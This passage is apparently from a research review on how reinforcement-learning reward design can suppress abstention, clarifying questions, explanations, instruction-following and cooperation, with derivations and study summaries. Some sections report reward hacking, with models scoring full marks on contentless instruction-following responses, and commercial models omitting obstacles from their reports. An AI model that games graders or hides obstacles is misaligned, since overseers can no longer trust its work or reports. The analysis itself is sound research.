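GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another problem once answers become rare. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whatever its penalty, because the division cancels the size of the gap between its reward and the reward for abstaining. If that one answer were correct, it would get +2.65. These advantages are equal and opposite, as if the developer had set the penalty to 1, so the break-even accuracy becomes 50%.

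Suppose accuracy on a question is 70% and the penalty is 4.5, so under the designed rule the model should refuse. In large groups, normalised training also discourages answers while they are common, but it encourages them once they are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. Che and colleagues show that the answer rate then settles at a level inversely proportional to the group size, which is the number of samples per question. They confirmed the cancellation by calculating the average update over every possible group and by running experiments that trained only the decision to answer, using a language model's recorded answers.

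Bottman and Oblomkov subtracted the group mean in training but didn't do this division. For their two-level puzzles, *Honesty Is a Race* calculates that dividing would move the threshold from a starting ratio of 1 to 0.77, the point where $r$ equals $b$. They didn't train a model with the division to check this.

### Silenced questions at two model sizes

Che and colleagues used RLOO for their main language-model experiments, so normalisation can't explain the collapse there. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions and required its first token to be either a signal that it would answer or a refusal. On 500 easy questions outside the training data, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. By update 8,000, it was 0.00002 or less in all three runs. When made to answer these questions, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right, as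 described in the previous section.

A matched set of runs differed only in that rewards on the hard questions no longer produced updates. In these runs, the median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout. Nothing about the easy questions had changed, so spillover from the hard questions is a well-supported explanation for the collapse. The measured gradients also match the theory. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's gradient was zero and the KL penalty's was below one billionth, while the reward's gradient in a matched run was 108.

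The 7-billion-parameter model had only one run. Given the option to refuse, it initially answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering collapsed within ten updates and stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 updates. Between updates 6,300 and 7,900, the median returned to 100%, but the average reached only 65% because the model still refused many of the easy questions. The theory predicts such late recoveries because the model keeps slowly learning which questions are worth answering, but a run of 1,000 updates would have ended before this one began.

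These experiments use one family of models, and the researchers built the question mixture so that answering everything would lose reward. They haven't tested free-text refusals that don't start with a fixed token. Wei and colleagues' ternary reward, described in the previous section, didn't lead to near-total refusal when a language model judged the answers. Che and colleagues point out that its penalty is already 1, so replacing the penalty with 1 changes nothing, and that answering may have gained reward on average in that training data.

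### Skill helps only if the model still tries

In *Honesty Is a Race*, attempts survived because the model got better at them while it was still making them. In Che and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model could already answer the silenced questions well enough to earn a positive reward, but it refused because of what it had learned from training on other questions.

Practice might eventually make the hard questions easy and remove the pressure to refuse, but a model that rarely answers gets little practice. Che and colleagues simulated a model whose accuracy could improve whenever it answered. Average accuracy needed to rise by 0.27 for answering everything to break even, but it had risen by only 0.005 when the collapse ended.

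Neither kind of collapse erased what the model had learned. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the Datalog model's internal activations to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones. After the collapse on two-level puzzles, the classifier still ranked a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time, although the model called almost every puzzle derivable.

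### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues' remedy is to stop treating abstention as an act during training. The model answers every question, and a separate output reports its confidence $c$, between 0 and 1. With $Y = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

The squared term rewards accurate confidence. If the model's true accuracy is $q$, the average push on its reported confidence $c$ is $2(q-c)$. This moves $c$ towards $q$ and doesn't fade as the model becomes more cautious. After training, the developer withholds any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, such as 82%.

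The weight $\alpha$ on correct answers must be above 1. With $\alpha = 0$, a model with accuracy $q$ and perfectly calibrated confidence would score $1 - q(1-q)$ on average, which is 0.79 at 30% accuracy and 0.91 at 10%. The model could therefore raise its score by becoming reliably wrong and reporting low confidence.

Che and colleagues used a weight of 2 with the same question mixture. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easy questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81% across three runs. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of its reported confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The larger model's single run ended with 98% of easy questions above the threshold, 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05.

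In both models, a small linear readout computed the confidence from the network's internal activations. This readout was the weak point at the start of training. It rated fewer than half of the easy questions as safe to answer, though the model got more than 90% of them right. The researchers didn't test whether a model that states its confidence in words would improve similarly.

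## Whether incidental helpfulness is trained away

An abstention replaces an answer, so it keeps earning the same reward while the model's answers improve. Incidental helpfulness usually accompanies an answer and shares its reward. For example, an assistant might explain a solution when the user asked only for the result, ask a clarifying question before starting on a vague request, or report that a missing file kept it from testing its code. A reward based only on task success doesn't target any of these behaviours.

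### Why rising success cancels out

Suppose a fraction $q$ of replies include the behaviour, and that it adds $d$ to the reward without changing the chance of success. If the task reward averages $T$, replies with the behaviour average $T + d$ and all replies together average $T + qd$. The behaviour's average advantage is

$$(T + d) - (T + qd) = d\,(1-q)$$

As the assistant gets better at the task, explanations keep their advantage because rewards rise equally for replies with and without them. If explanations add 0.05 to the reward and appear in 40% of replies, they raise the baseline by 0.02, so their advantage is +0.03 whether the task reward averages 0.2 or 0.9. The partly useful reply in the opening example lost its advantage because its total reward stayed at 0.5 while the baseline rose.

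A rising baseline alone therefore can't make training discourage such a behaviour. If the behaviour lowers reward on average, so that $d$ is negative, training discourages it from the first update, however poor the model is. The average push on its logit is $d\,q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of replies that include the behaviour. If $d = -0.05$, the push is −0.012 when $q$ is 40% and about −0.0005 when $q$ is 1%.

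The result assumes that replies with the behaviour succeed as often as replies without it. If their average task reward differs by $\Delta$, the advantage becomes $(1-q)(d+\Delta)$. A reversal then requires $d + \Delta$ to change sign during training.

### Costs that grow with skill

A fixed penalty per token costs the same at every stage of training, so it can't cause a reversal. A discount can turn training against clarifying questions, because each turn of delay costs more once the agent expects a larger reward. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, multiply the reward by 0.7 for each turn of a conversation that passes before the model solves a problem. Suppose that an agent gets one attempt and can ask a question first, which delays the reward by one turn. With made-up success rates:

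| | Success when guessing | Success after asking | Discounted reward for asking | Asking minus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 30% | 60% | 0.42 | +0.12 |
| Late, agent has learned what users usually mean | 80% | 95% | 0.67 | −0.14 |
| Late, request is still ambiguous | 47.5% | 95% | 0.67 | +0.19 |

In the second row, the question now wastes most users' time, though the remaining 20% would still have benefited from it. In the third, the request has two equally likely meanings and the agent can't tell which the user intends, so asking becomes more valuable as the agent gets better at the task itself.

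Reporting an obstacle can reduce reward in a different way, because a report that admits failure may replace one that looks successful. Suppose a grader gives 0.3 partial credit for honestly reporting a missing file, while a report that hides the problem passes 10% of the time early in training and 60% of the time once the model writes more convincingly. Honesty then has a positive advantage early in training and a negative one later. This is the same break-even rule that applies to abstention, with concealment in place of a guess.

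### How GRPO magnifies a small cost

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards. On a right-or-wrong task, this shrinks as the model approaches perfect performance, so a fixed reduction in reward from a side behaviour has a larger effect.

A side cost of 0.1 is realistic. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, subtract that amount for each question that a simulated user has to think about but can't answer. Take a behaviour with $d = -0.1$ that appears in half the replies, independently of success. In a large group with success rate $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p) + d^2q(1-q)$, and the behaviour's advantage is:

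| Success rate | Standard deviation | Advantage without division | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 90% | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.16 |
| 99% | 0.11 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| 100% | 0.05 | −0.05 | −1.00 |

In the last row, every reply succeeds, so the replies differ only in the side penalty. The size of the penalty cancels out, so a penalty of 0.001 would give the same −1.

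With groups of eight, the pressure to drop the behaviour rises sooner than the table shows. At a success rate of 99%, most groups contain only successes and would normally produce no update. When the behaviour lowers reward, these groups produce updates that only discourage it, and its average advantage is roughly −0.9 instead of −0.45.

A small penalty that hardly mattered while the model was learning the task can remove the behaviour once the model has mastered it. In a record of how often the behaviour occurs, this might look like a reversal, but the division never changes the sign. Small bonuses grow in the same way, so a developer who gives a small reward for good explanations should find that it becomes more effective late in training. These predictions follow from the formula, and Sun and colleagues' experiments don't isolate the effect.

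### Habits that don't affect the reward

If a habit doesn't affect the reward, its average advantage is zero, but chance can still make it more or less common. Suppose four of the eight replies in a group end with an offer of further help, and one reply is wrong. GRPO gives the wrong reply an advantage of −2.65 and each correct one +0.38. The group's average push on the offer's logit is then −0.19 if the wrong reply contains the offer and +0.19 if it doesn't.

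The two cases are equally likely, but they rarely cancel exactly over many groups. After 100 groups with pushes of this size and a learning rate of 1, the logit would typically move by about 1.9, enough to take the habit from 50% of replies to 87% or 13%. Real training uses far smaller steps and averages over many prompts, so the drift is slower. The pushes also shrink as a habit becomes rare, because few groups contain it, so a habit that has drifted close to zero tends to stay there.

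The ordinary softmax gradient can also move a neutral habit in a consistent direction, because it favours the more common of two equally good acts, as Barzdukas and colleagues proved. Suppose 80% of replies are wrong, 14% are correct without an explanation and 6% are correct with one, and each kind has its own logit. Solving the equations for the average update shows that by the time 95% of replies are correct, the share of correct replies that include an explanation has fallen from 30% to about 8%, even though the explanation's advantage was positive throughout.

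If 70% of the correct replies had included an explanation at the start, the share would have risen to 92% instead. From either starting point, it would have stayed the same under the natural gradient, or if the model chose separately whether to explain after answering. A language model probably falls somewhere between these cases, since its parameters affect both the answer and its writing style.

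### Clarifying questions survive when they pay

Cook and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B to solve mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher model that knew the solution. The reward depended only on solving the problem and was discounted for each turn. Before reinforcement learning, they taught some models to imitate dialogues to which they had added informative questions.

Cook and colleagues found that these models kept asking questions throughout reinforcement learning. No KL penalty held them close to their starting behaviour, so the questions probably survived because the teacher's answers helped. Models without this preparation learned to ask questions only slowly. As with abstention, training could reinforce the behaviour only once the model sometimes produced it.

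Another test used problems whose details a simulated user revealed one at a time. The prepared model was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question as it had been before training. A version trained only to give correct answers in a single turn solved 63.7% of the mathematics problems, compared with 62.7% before training and 69.9% for the version trained in conversation. So training for correct answers alone didn't make the model noticeably worse at solving problems from incomplete requests, though these percentages don't measure how often it asked for clarification.

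In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded clarifying questions directly. Another language model scored each question for qualities such as relevance and clarity, and there was no reward for completing the task. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on tasks such as booking a restaurant still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. The reward for question quality rose early and then levelled off instead of falling. This fits the derivation, since a behaviour that receives a bonus keeps a positive advantage however high the baseline climbs. But the questions were no longer incidental, because they were rewarded directly. Acikgoz and colleagues note that their reward has no penalty for unnecessary questions and could encourage a model to ask too many.

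Asking less can also be an improvement. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) tested a model trained to ask questions as a customer-service agent, without further training. Its success rate on retail tasks was 34% and 32% under two prompts, compared with 13% and 12% for the same model without that earlier training, and it asked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer questions per conversation. A case study in *IntentRL* (2026) describes an agent that kept repeating similar questions after its first stage of training and did so much less after the second. If helpfulness were measured only by the number of questions asked, both changes would look like losses.

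### Questions that rise and then fall

Sun and colleagues tracked different kinds of questions while training Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter model, to find the functions in a software project that needed changing. A simulated user gave vague instructions but had access to the precise ones. The reward combined task success, question quality, and how well the model followed the user's preferences about how to interact. The model lost 0.1 for a question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that would make the user do extra work, and it gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer.

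Over 200 updates, the average number of questions per session rose from 0.5 to 1.2, mostly because the agent asked more easy ones. Questions that the user couldn't answer became more common at first, then less common.

The advantage of these questions was probably negative throughout, despite the apparent reversal, because they brought no information and carried a penalty of 0.1. More likely, good questions earned reward, which made the agent more likely to ask questions of any kind until it learned which ones to avoid. The algorithm also limits each response's reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the group average. A penalty therefore has no effect on a response that would have earned nothing anyway, and starts to matter only as the agent begins to succeed.

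A version trained without the reward for question quality also improved its task score, but it came to rely too much on the user, asking more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or that required extra work. Training evidently didn't start to discourage questions as the agent got better at the task.

In a later study, 33 people with programming experience worked with the fully trained agent. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants rated the number of questions as about right in 79% of cases. Some still complained that its questions were excessive or generic.

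### Losses when the reward covers only the task

Sun and colleagues also trained a version on task success alone. The table gives its scores on the software task and on a research task that required searching for documents. The question score is the share of sessions that required little effort from the user. It falls if the agent asks bad questions or gives a wrong answer to a vague request without asking anything.

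| Training | Software: task | Software: questions | Software: preferences | Research: task | Research: questions | Research: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |

In these final scores, only preference-following clearly declined under the task reward, by 12 points on one task and 17 on the other. The question score hardly changed, although the paper describes both kinds of helpfulness as gradually degrading. The full reward prevented the decline with almost no loss of task performance, so the two goals weren't in strong conflict.

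Another version kept the rewards for the task and for good questions but left out the one for preferences. On preferences that hadn't appeared in training, its average score rose, then fell after about 100 updates. Compliance with one of them, a request to use the JSON data format, dropped from nearly 100% to about 30%.

This result is the closest of these to an example of an unrewarded behaviour rising and then falling, but it doesn't show that the behaviour's advantage changed sign. The drop could come from drift, a small conflict between the format and the rewarded behaviour, or something the model learned under other preferences. The score also covers only sessions in which the agent asked a question, so a change in when it asks can change the average.

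In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one to three instructions to each of 420 mathematics problems and measured how often a model followed all of them. The instructions, such as avoiding commas or staying under a word limit, had nothing to do with whether an answer was right. The researchers then trained four models with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers.

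| Model | Followed all instructions, before | Followed all instructions, after | Mathematics accuracy, before | Mathematics accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 10.5% | 13.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 8.3% | 18.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 7.9% | 20.7% | 32.6% |

All four models followed instructions less often after training, but three of the declines were only two to eight problems out of 420. Qwen2.5-7B declined by 23 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance. Adding a reward of 0.1 for marking off the reasoning in the required format brought that model's instruction-following rate back to 14.5%, though its mathematics accuracy was 24.8% instead of 28.4%.

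Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning is part of the cause, because it puts more text between the instruction and the final answer. They continued training another model with different limits on response length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, it followed all the instructions on 19.1% of problems, up from 17.1% before this training. With a limit of 8,000, the figure fell to 14.3%. Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning, without any further training, raised Qwen3-32B's rate from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently still follow many of the instructions it had been ignoring. Fu and colleagues compared models before and after training, so their results don't show whether compliance rose before it fell.

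A reward for following instructions can cause the opposite problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that after publicly released models were trained on checkable instructions, they followed more of them but wrote worse responses. Even leading models could get full marks for responses with little real content. What a model loses therefore seems to depend more on what the reward leaves out than on whether the behaviour is the main task or an extra. Adding a bonus based on the probability a model assigns to the response kept quality near or above its earlier level.

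Evidence on explanations is more limited. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and tested whether another model could work out the answer from the written reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to ensure reasoning that a reader can check. It also suggests that models can solve some of the tasks without reasoning. On such tasks, a clear explanation would earn no extra reward, so drift or a small length penalty could remove it.

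### Losing a behaviour as part of a bundle

A behaviour can also disappear because it belongs to a larger pattern that training discards. To show this, Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters who answered the same multiple-choice questions. "Alice" answered correctly when the prompt was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B. "Bob" did the reverse. After this stage, the model behaved like each character about half the time.

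They then used reinforcement learning on prompts with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model learned to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on label A but fell from 0.40 to 0 on label B, because Alice refuses prompts with label B. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model could still have answered them.

The reward never scored a refusal on label B. Alice's refusals became universal because she also answered label A questions correctly. The same happened with 20 characters, each of whom answered questions with three of six labels. Training on three labels selected the one character who answered all three, and accuracy on the other three labels fell to zero.

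Bob's advantage on label A was negative from the first update, since he refused every question there, so the experiment doesn't involve a reversal. With three bundles, however, the reversal from the earlier sections can affect behaviour that never changes the reward. Suppose a model has three ways of writing code, and only the careful style includes explanations:

| Style | Reward | Early probability | Early advantage | Late probability | Late advantage |
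|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloppy, no explanation | 0.2 | 70% | −0.14 | 5% | −0.59 |
| Careful, with explanation | 0.6 | 25% | +0.27 | 25% | −0.19 |
| Polished, no explanation | 0.9 | 5% | +0.57 | 70% | +0.11 |

Explanations become more common while the careful style is displacing the sloppy one, then less common as the polished style takes over. The explanation itself doesn't reduce reward, so $d$ is zero in the earlier formula. $\Delta$ changes sign because the code without explanations gets better.

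How often training removes incidental helpfulness depends on how tightly a model's habits are linked. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately linked them as tightly as possible, and they describe their construction as artificial. A model that can explain polished code as easily as careful code could keep explaining its code while changing its coding style.

### Unreported obstacles in GPT-6.2 Astra

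Two recent commercial models show a loss of this general kind, but there isn't enough evidence to explain it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the same finding from the system card, the safety report released with the models. He warns that the similar scores on the other tests may be less reassuring than they look, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

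OpenAI has not established what causes the omissions. One possibility is that shorter reports leave less room to mention obstacles. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company's own guide describes the model as writing more concisely by default. Training might also have favoured reports that looked complete, or a general style that happened to include fewer admissions of trouble. Comparing two released models can't separate these explanations, or show whether either model reported obstacles more often earlier in its training. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, so the models can still report obstacles when prompted to.

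## Whether cooperation is reinforced and then lost

The reward for cooperating depends partly on other agents, which may be learning at the same time, whereas the reward for asking a clarifying question depends mostly on the agent and its user. Long before GRPO existed, game theorists studied agents learning alongside one another. In many of their models, a player's expectations rise with its payoffs, so the results are directly relevant to whether rising expectations can destroy cooperation.

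### Judging a payoff against an aspiration

The usual setting is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With typical payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds.

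One of the oldest learning rules for this game is the Bush-Mosteller rule, which grew out of a psychological model from 1955. Each player has a probability of cooperating and an aspiration level, which is the payoff it compares its latest payoff with. A payoff above the aspiration makes the player more likely to repeat its act, and a payoff below it makes the player more likely to switch. Masuda and Nakamura (2011), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, turn the gap between the payoff $r$ and the aspiration $A$ into a signal between −1 and 1:

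$$s = \tanh\big[\beta\,(r - A)\big]$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the player reacts. A signal of +0.4 moves the probability of the latest act 40% of the way to one, and a signal of −0.4 moves it 40% of the way to zero.

Suppose a player with $\beta = 0.5$ cooperates half the time and has just received 3 for mutual cooperation. If its aspiration is 2, the signal is +0.46 and its probability of cooperating rises to 73%. If its aspiration is 4, the signal is −0.46 and the probability falls to 27%. A large enough rise in aspiration would therefore make the same payoff discourage cooperation instead of reinforcing it.

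The remaining question is whether cooperation can raise the aspiration that far. In the models with moving aspirations, the aspiration is a running average of past payoffs:

$$A_{t+1} = (1-h)\,A_t + h\,r_t$$

where $h$ sets how fast it adapts. Under steady mutual cooperation every payoff is 3, so the gap between the aspiration and 3 shrinks by a fraction $h$ each round. With $h = 0.1$ and a starting aspiration of 2, the aspiration reaches 2.65 after 10 rounds and 2.88 after 20, but it never passes 3. The reinforcement fades towards zero without turning negative.

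A payoff of 5 can push the aspiration higher. Suppose both aspirations have reached 3 when one player defects by mistake. The players react strongly, so each keeps its act after a payoff above its aspiration and switches after one below it:

| Round | Player who made the mistake | Aspiration afterwards | Other player | Aspiration afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, gets 5 | 3.20 | Cooperates, gets 0 | 2.70 |
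| 2 | Defects, gets 1 | 2.98 | Defects, gets 1 | 2.53 |
| 3 | Cooperates, gets 3 | 2.98 | Cooperates, gets 3 | 2.58 |

After the first round, the player who made the mistake has an aspiration above 3 and would find mutual cooperation disappointing. But the other player retaliates in the second round, and the poor payoff lowers the first player's aspiration below 3 before both cooperate again. Tanabe and Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, describe the same recovery in their simulations.

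The payoffs also limit how far the two aspirations can rise together. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3, while exploitation pays one player 5 and the other 0, an average of 2.5, so the pair can never average more than 3. If both players adapt at the same rate and start with aspirations of 3 or less, at least one will always have an aspiration that mutual cooperation can meet.

### A partner who never retaliates

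A rising aspiration does destroy the learner's cooperation when its partner cooperates unconditionally. Masuda and Nakamura paired their learner with such a partner for 1,000 rounds, with a 2% chance of a mistake in each act. The learner rarely cooperated and earned more than 4.5 per round. Its aspiration settled at its average payoff, so the payoff of 3 from returning to mutual cooperation would have been below its aspiration.

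With the same partner, a learner with a fixed aspiration of 2 would cooperate more, about half the time over a long game. Payoffs of 3 and 5 both exceed its aspiration, so it would repeat its last act until a mistake switched it to the other one. A moving aspiration removes this indifference because a run of 5s raises it above 3.

Success did turn the learner against cooperation in this case, but that requires a partner that keeps cooperating however often it is exploited. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move, the same learner cooperated in about half the rounds and earned about 2.5 per round.

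### Why an aspiration is not a baseline

An aspiration level, like the baseline in a policy gradient, is a number that the algorithm compares with a payoff. Unlike that baseline, which cancels out of the average update, an aspiration level often affects it.

Suppose a partner always defects, so cooperating pays 0 and defecting pays 1. A learner cooperates 20% of the time, and its signal is one-tenth of the gap between payoff and aspiration. The table gives the average change in its probability of cooperating, in percentage points:

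| Aspiration | After cooperating (20% of rounds) | After defecting (80% of rounds) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −1.6 |
| 2 | −4 | +8 | +5.6 |

With an aspiration of 2, both actions give the learner less reward than it aspires to, so it moves away from whichever one it just took. Because it defects more often than it cooperates, it moves away from defecting more often, and on average it becomes more cooperative even though cooperating brings a lower reward. In a softmax policy gradient, by contrast, the average gradient on cooperation's logit would be −0.16 whether the baseline were 0 or 2.

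The aspiration does cancel if every payoff exceeds it. With a signal of $k(r-A)$, the average change in the probability $p$ of cooperating is then

$$p(1-p)\,k\,(r_C - r_D)$$

where $r_C$ and $r_D$ are the payoffs for cooperating and defecting. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, note that earlier theorists connected this special case to the replicator equation, which also describes natural policy gradients. Once some payoffs fall below the aspiration, the cancellation fails, because a negative signal removes a share of the act's own probability and so affects common acts most.

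Results about aspirations therefore can't be applied directly to PPO or GRPO. In the older aspiration models, a higher comparison level can itself change what a player learns on average, and can favour cooperation.

### When cooperation survives moving aspirations

An aspiration that is too low can harm cooperation as much as one that is too high. Tanabe and Masuda show that when aspirations are fixed and players react strongly, two players sustain mutual cooperation only if both aspirations lie between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, here 1 and 3. Players with higher aspirations abandon mutual cooperation, while those with lower ones are satisfied with mutual defection and keep defecting.

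Izquierdo and colleagues studied how such players reach cooperation by replicating a model that Macy and Flache published in 2002, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a fixed aspiration of 2. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players, and in theory they eventually settle on it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the players were almost certain to be cooperating after 512 rounds, but with a rate of 1/16 they still cooperated only about 37% of the time after two million rounds.

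The delay arises because cooperation builds up gradually and collapses suddenly. If two players with the higher learning rate each cooperate 90% of the time, a round of mutual cooperation raises this to 92.5%, but a round in which only one defects lowers it to 45% for both. They need a long unbroken run of mutual cooperation to become nearly certain to cooperate, though larger learning steps shorten the run they need. Occasional mistakes can greatly reduce cooperation by interrupting these runs.

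Mistakes do more damage when aspirations are low. At an aspiration of 0.5, mutual defection also satisfies both players. Izquierdo and colleagues started pairs at 90% cooperation, and without mistakes about 70% settled on cooperating. With occasional mistakes, the simulations suggest pairs end up mostly defecting, because one mistaken defection is enough to disturb mutual cooperation, while pairs escape mutual defection only if both players cooperate at once.

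Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) proved a result more favourable to cooperation when aspirations move. In their model, a player may switch actions only if its payoff falls short of its aspiration, and the probability of switching depends on the size of the shortfall. Aspirations follow past payoffs and occasionally shift at random. If aspirations update slowly enough and the random shifts are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time. The proof relies on players tending to repeat their latest action, which Macy and Flache's players don't do.

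Masuda and Nakamura found that the strength of the reaction matters too. In their simulations, Macy and Flache's rule with moving aspirations produced much less cooperation than their own rule, probably because Macy and Flache's signals were too weak. Under Masuda and Nakamura's rule, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two learners mostly cooperated once $\beta$, the strength of the reaction, was above about 2.7 and aspirations moved slowly. At $\beta = 3$, a payoff just 1 above the aspiration gives a signal of 0.995, so the player almost always repeats the act. Cooperation was established within a hundred rounds and largely survived even when players made mistakes 10% of the time.

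Aspirations can also adapt too slowly. If they move by less than about 3% of the gap between aspiration and payoff each round, 1,000 rounds may not bring a badly chosen starting aspiration into the useful range. The best results came from aspirations that moved slowly enough that a single lucky payoff had little effect, but fast enough to adjust to the payoffs available in the game.

Rising aspirations can also move players from mutual defection to cooperation. Tanabe and Masuda modelled two players who each get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The players settle into defecting, with aspirations near 2. If one then cooperates by mistake, the other gets 5. Its aspiration rises to 2.3 if aspirations move a fraction $h = 0.1$ of the way towards the latest payoff each round. A payoff of 2 is now below that player's aspiration,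 so it tries cooperating, and its partner gets 5. After a few rounds, both have aspirations above 2 and both switch to cooperation. Tanabe and Masuda calculate that this works when $h$ is below about 0.18.

In *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, Palomino and Vega-Redondo (1999) rematched the players in a population each round and gave them all the same aspiration, based on a statistic such as the population's average payoff. Some cooperation persisted. This shared aspiration resembles a group-mean baseline, but it can still affect the average update because of how the players learn from it.

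The results are less favourable for players with fixed neighbours. In Shi, Wei and colleagues' *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2021), cooperators' aspirations rise as cooperation spreads. But cooperators at the edge of a cluster earn less because some of their neighbours defect, and eventually their payoffs no longer meet their aspirations.

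### Policy gradients penalise one-shot cooperation from the start

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a policy-gradient learner has no period in which cooperation is reinforced. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability $q$. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the action value of cooperating is $3q$ and that of defecting is $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$, so defecting is better by $1+q$ for any $q$. With only two acts, the worse one has a negative advantage from the first update, so a rising baseline can't turn its advantage from positive to negative.

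The baseline wouldn't rise anyway if both players were learning. The table shows what happens as two identical players become less cooperative:

| Both players cooperate | Action value of cooperating | Action value of defecting | Value | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| 50% of the time | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 10% of the time | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.29 | −0.99 |

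The value falls by more than half during training, and cooperation's advantage becomes more negative. Earlier sections showed that the value never falls when rewards are fixed and updates are exact, but here each player's rewards change because the other player is also learning.

In a repeated game, cooperating can have a higher action value than defecting if the partner reciprocates. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player that always cooperates earns 30 in total, while one that always defects earns 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others. If the partner defects in every round, always cooperating earns 0 and always defecting earns 10. Whether training favours cooperation therefore depends on what the partner has learned.

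### A shared resource collapses and recovers

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained agents that appear to cooperate, stop, and later recover. The agents collected apples on a map where apples grew back faster near other apples. If the agents took every apple in an area, none grew back there until the next episode. Agents could also hit each other with a beam that removed the target from the game for 25 steps.

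Training went through three phases:

| Phase | Episodes | Behaviour | Apples collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naivety | Up to about 900 | Agents begin by moving at random, then learn to find apples | Near the highest level reached in training |
| Tragedy | About 900 to 1,500 | Agents harvest so fast that the apples run out | Fall to less than half the starting level |
| Maturity | After about 1,500 | Agents remove one another with the beam, and the apples last longer | Recover to slightly above the starting level |

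A rising baseline can't explain the collapse. The agents used deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate, without subtracting a baseline. Returns also fell sharply during the collapse, so a value baseline would have fallen with them.

The early restraint was also probably not learned cooperation. The untrained agents left apples behind because they moved at random, and this restraint disappeared as they became better at harvesting. Judged by how many apples remained, the agents would appear to lose cooperation, even though training may never have reinforced it.

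The other agents' growing skill is a better explanation. Suppose leaving an apple on the tree produces three more apples later. A lone agent collects all three, so waiting is better than taking one apple now. If twelve equally fast agents share the area, the agent that waits can expect only a quarter of an apple. These numbers are made up, but the example fits the experiments by Perolat and colleagues, in which a single agent on its own map learned to harvest sustainably.

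The recovery also fits this account. Removing competitors leaves fewer agents harvesting the apples, so an agent that waits is more likely to collect the new growth. In a version without the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. When only one of twelve agents could use the beam, it defended a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more apples than the others. The later restraint therefore came partly from conflict, which makes it a poor example of agents learning to cooperate.

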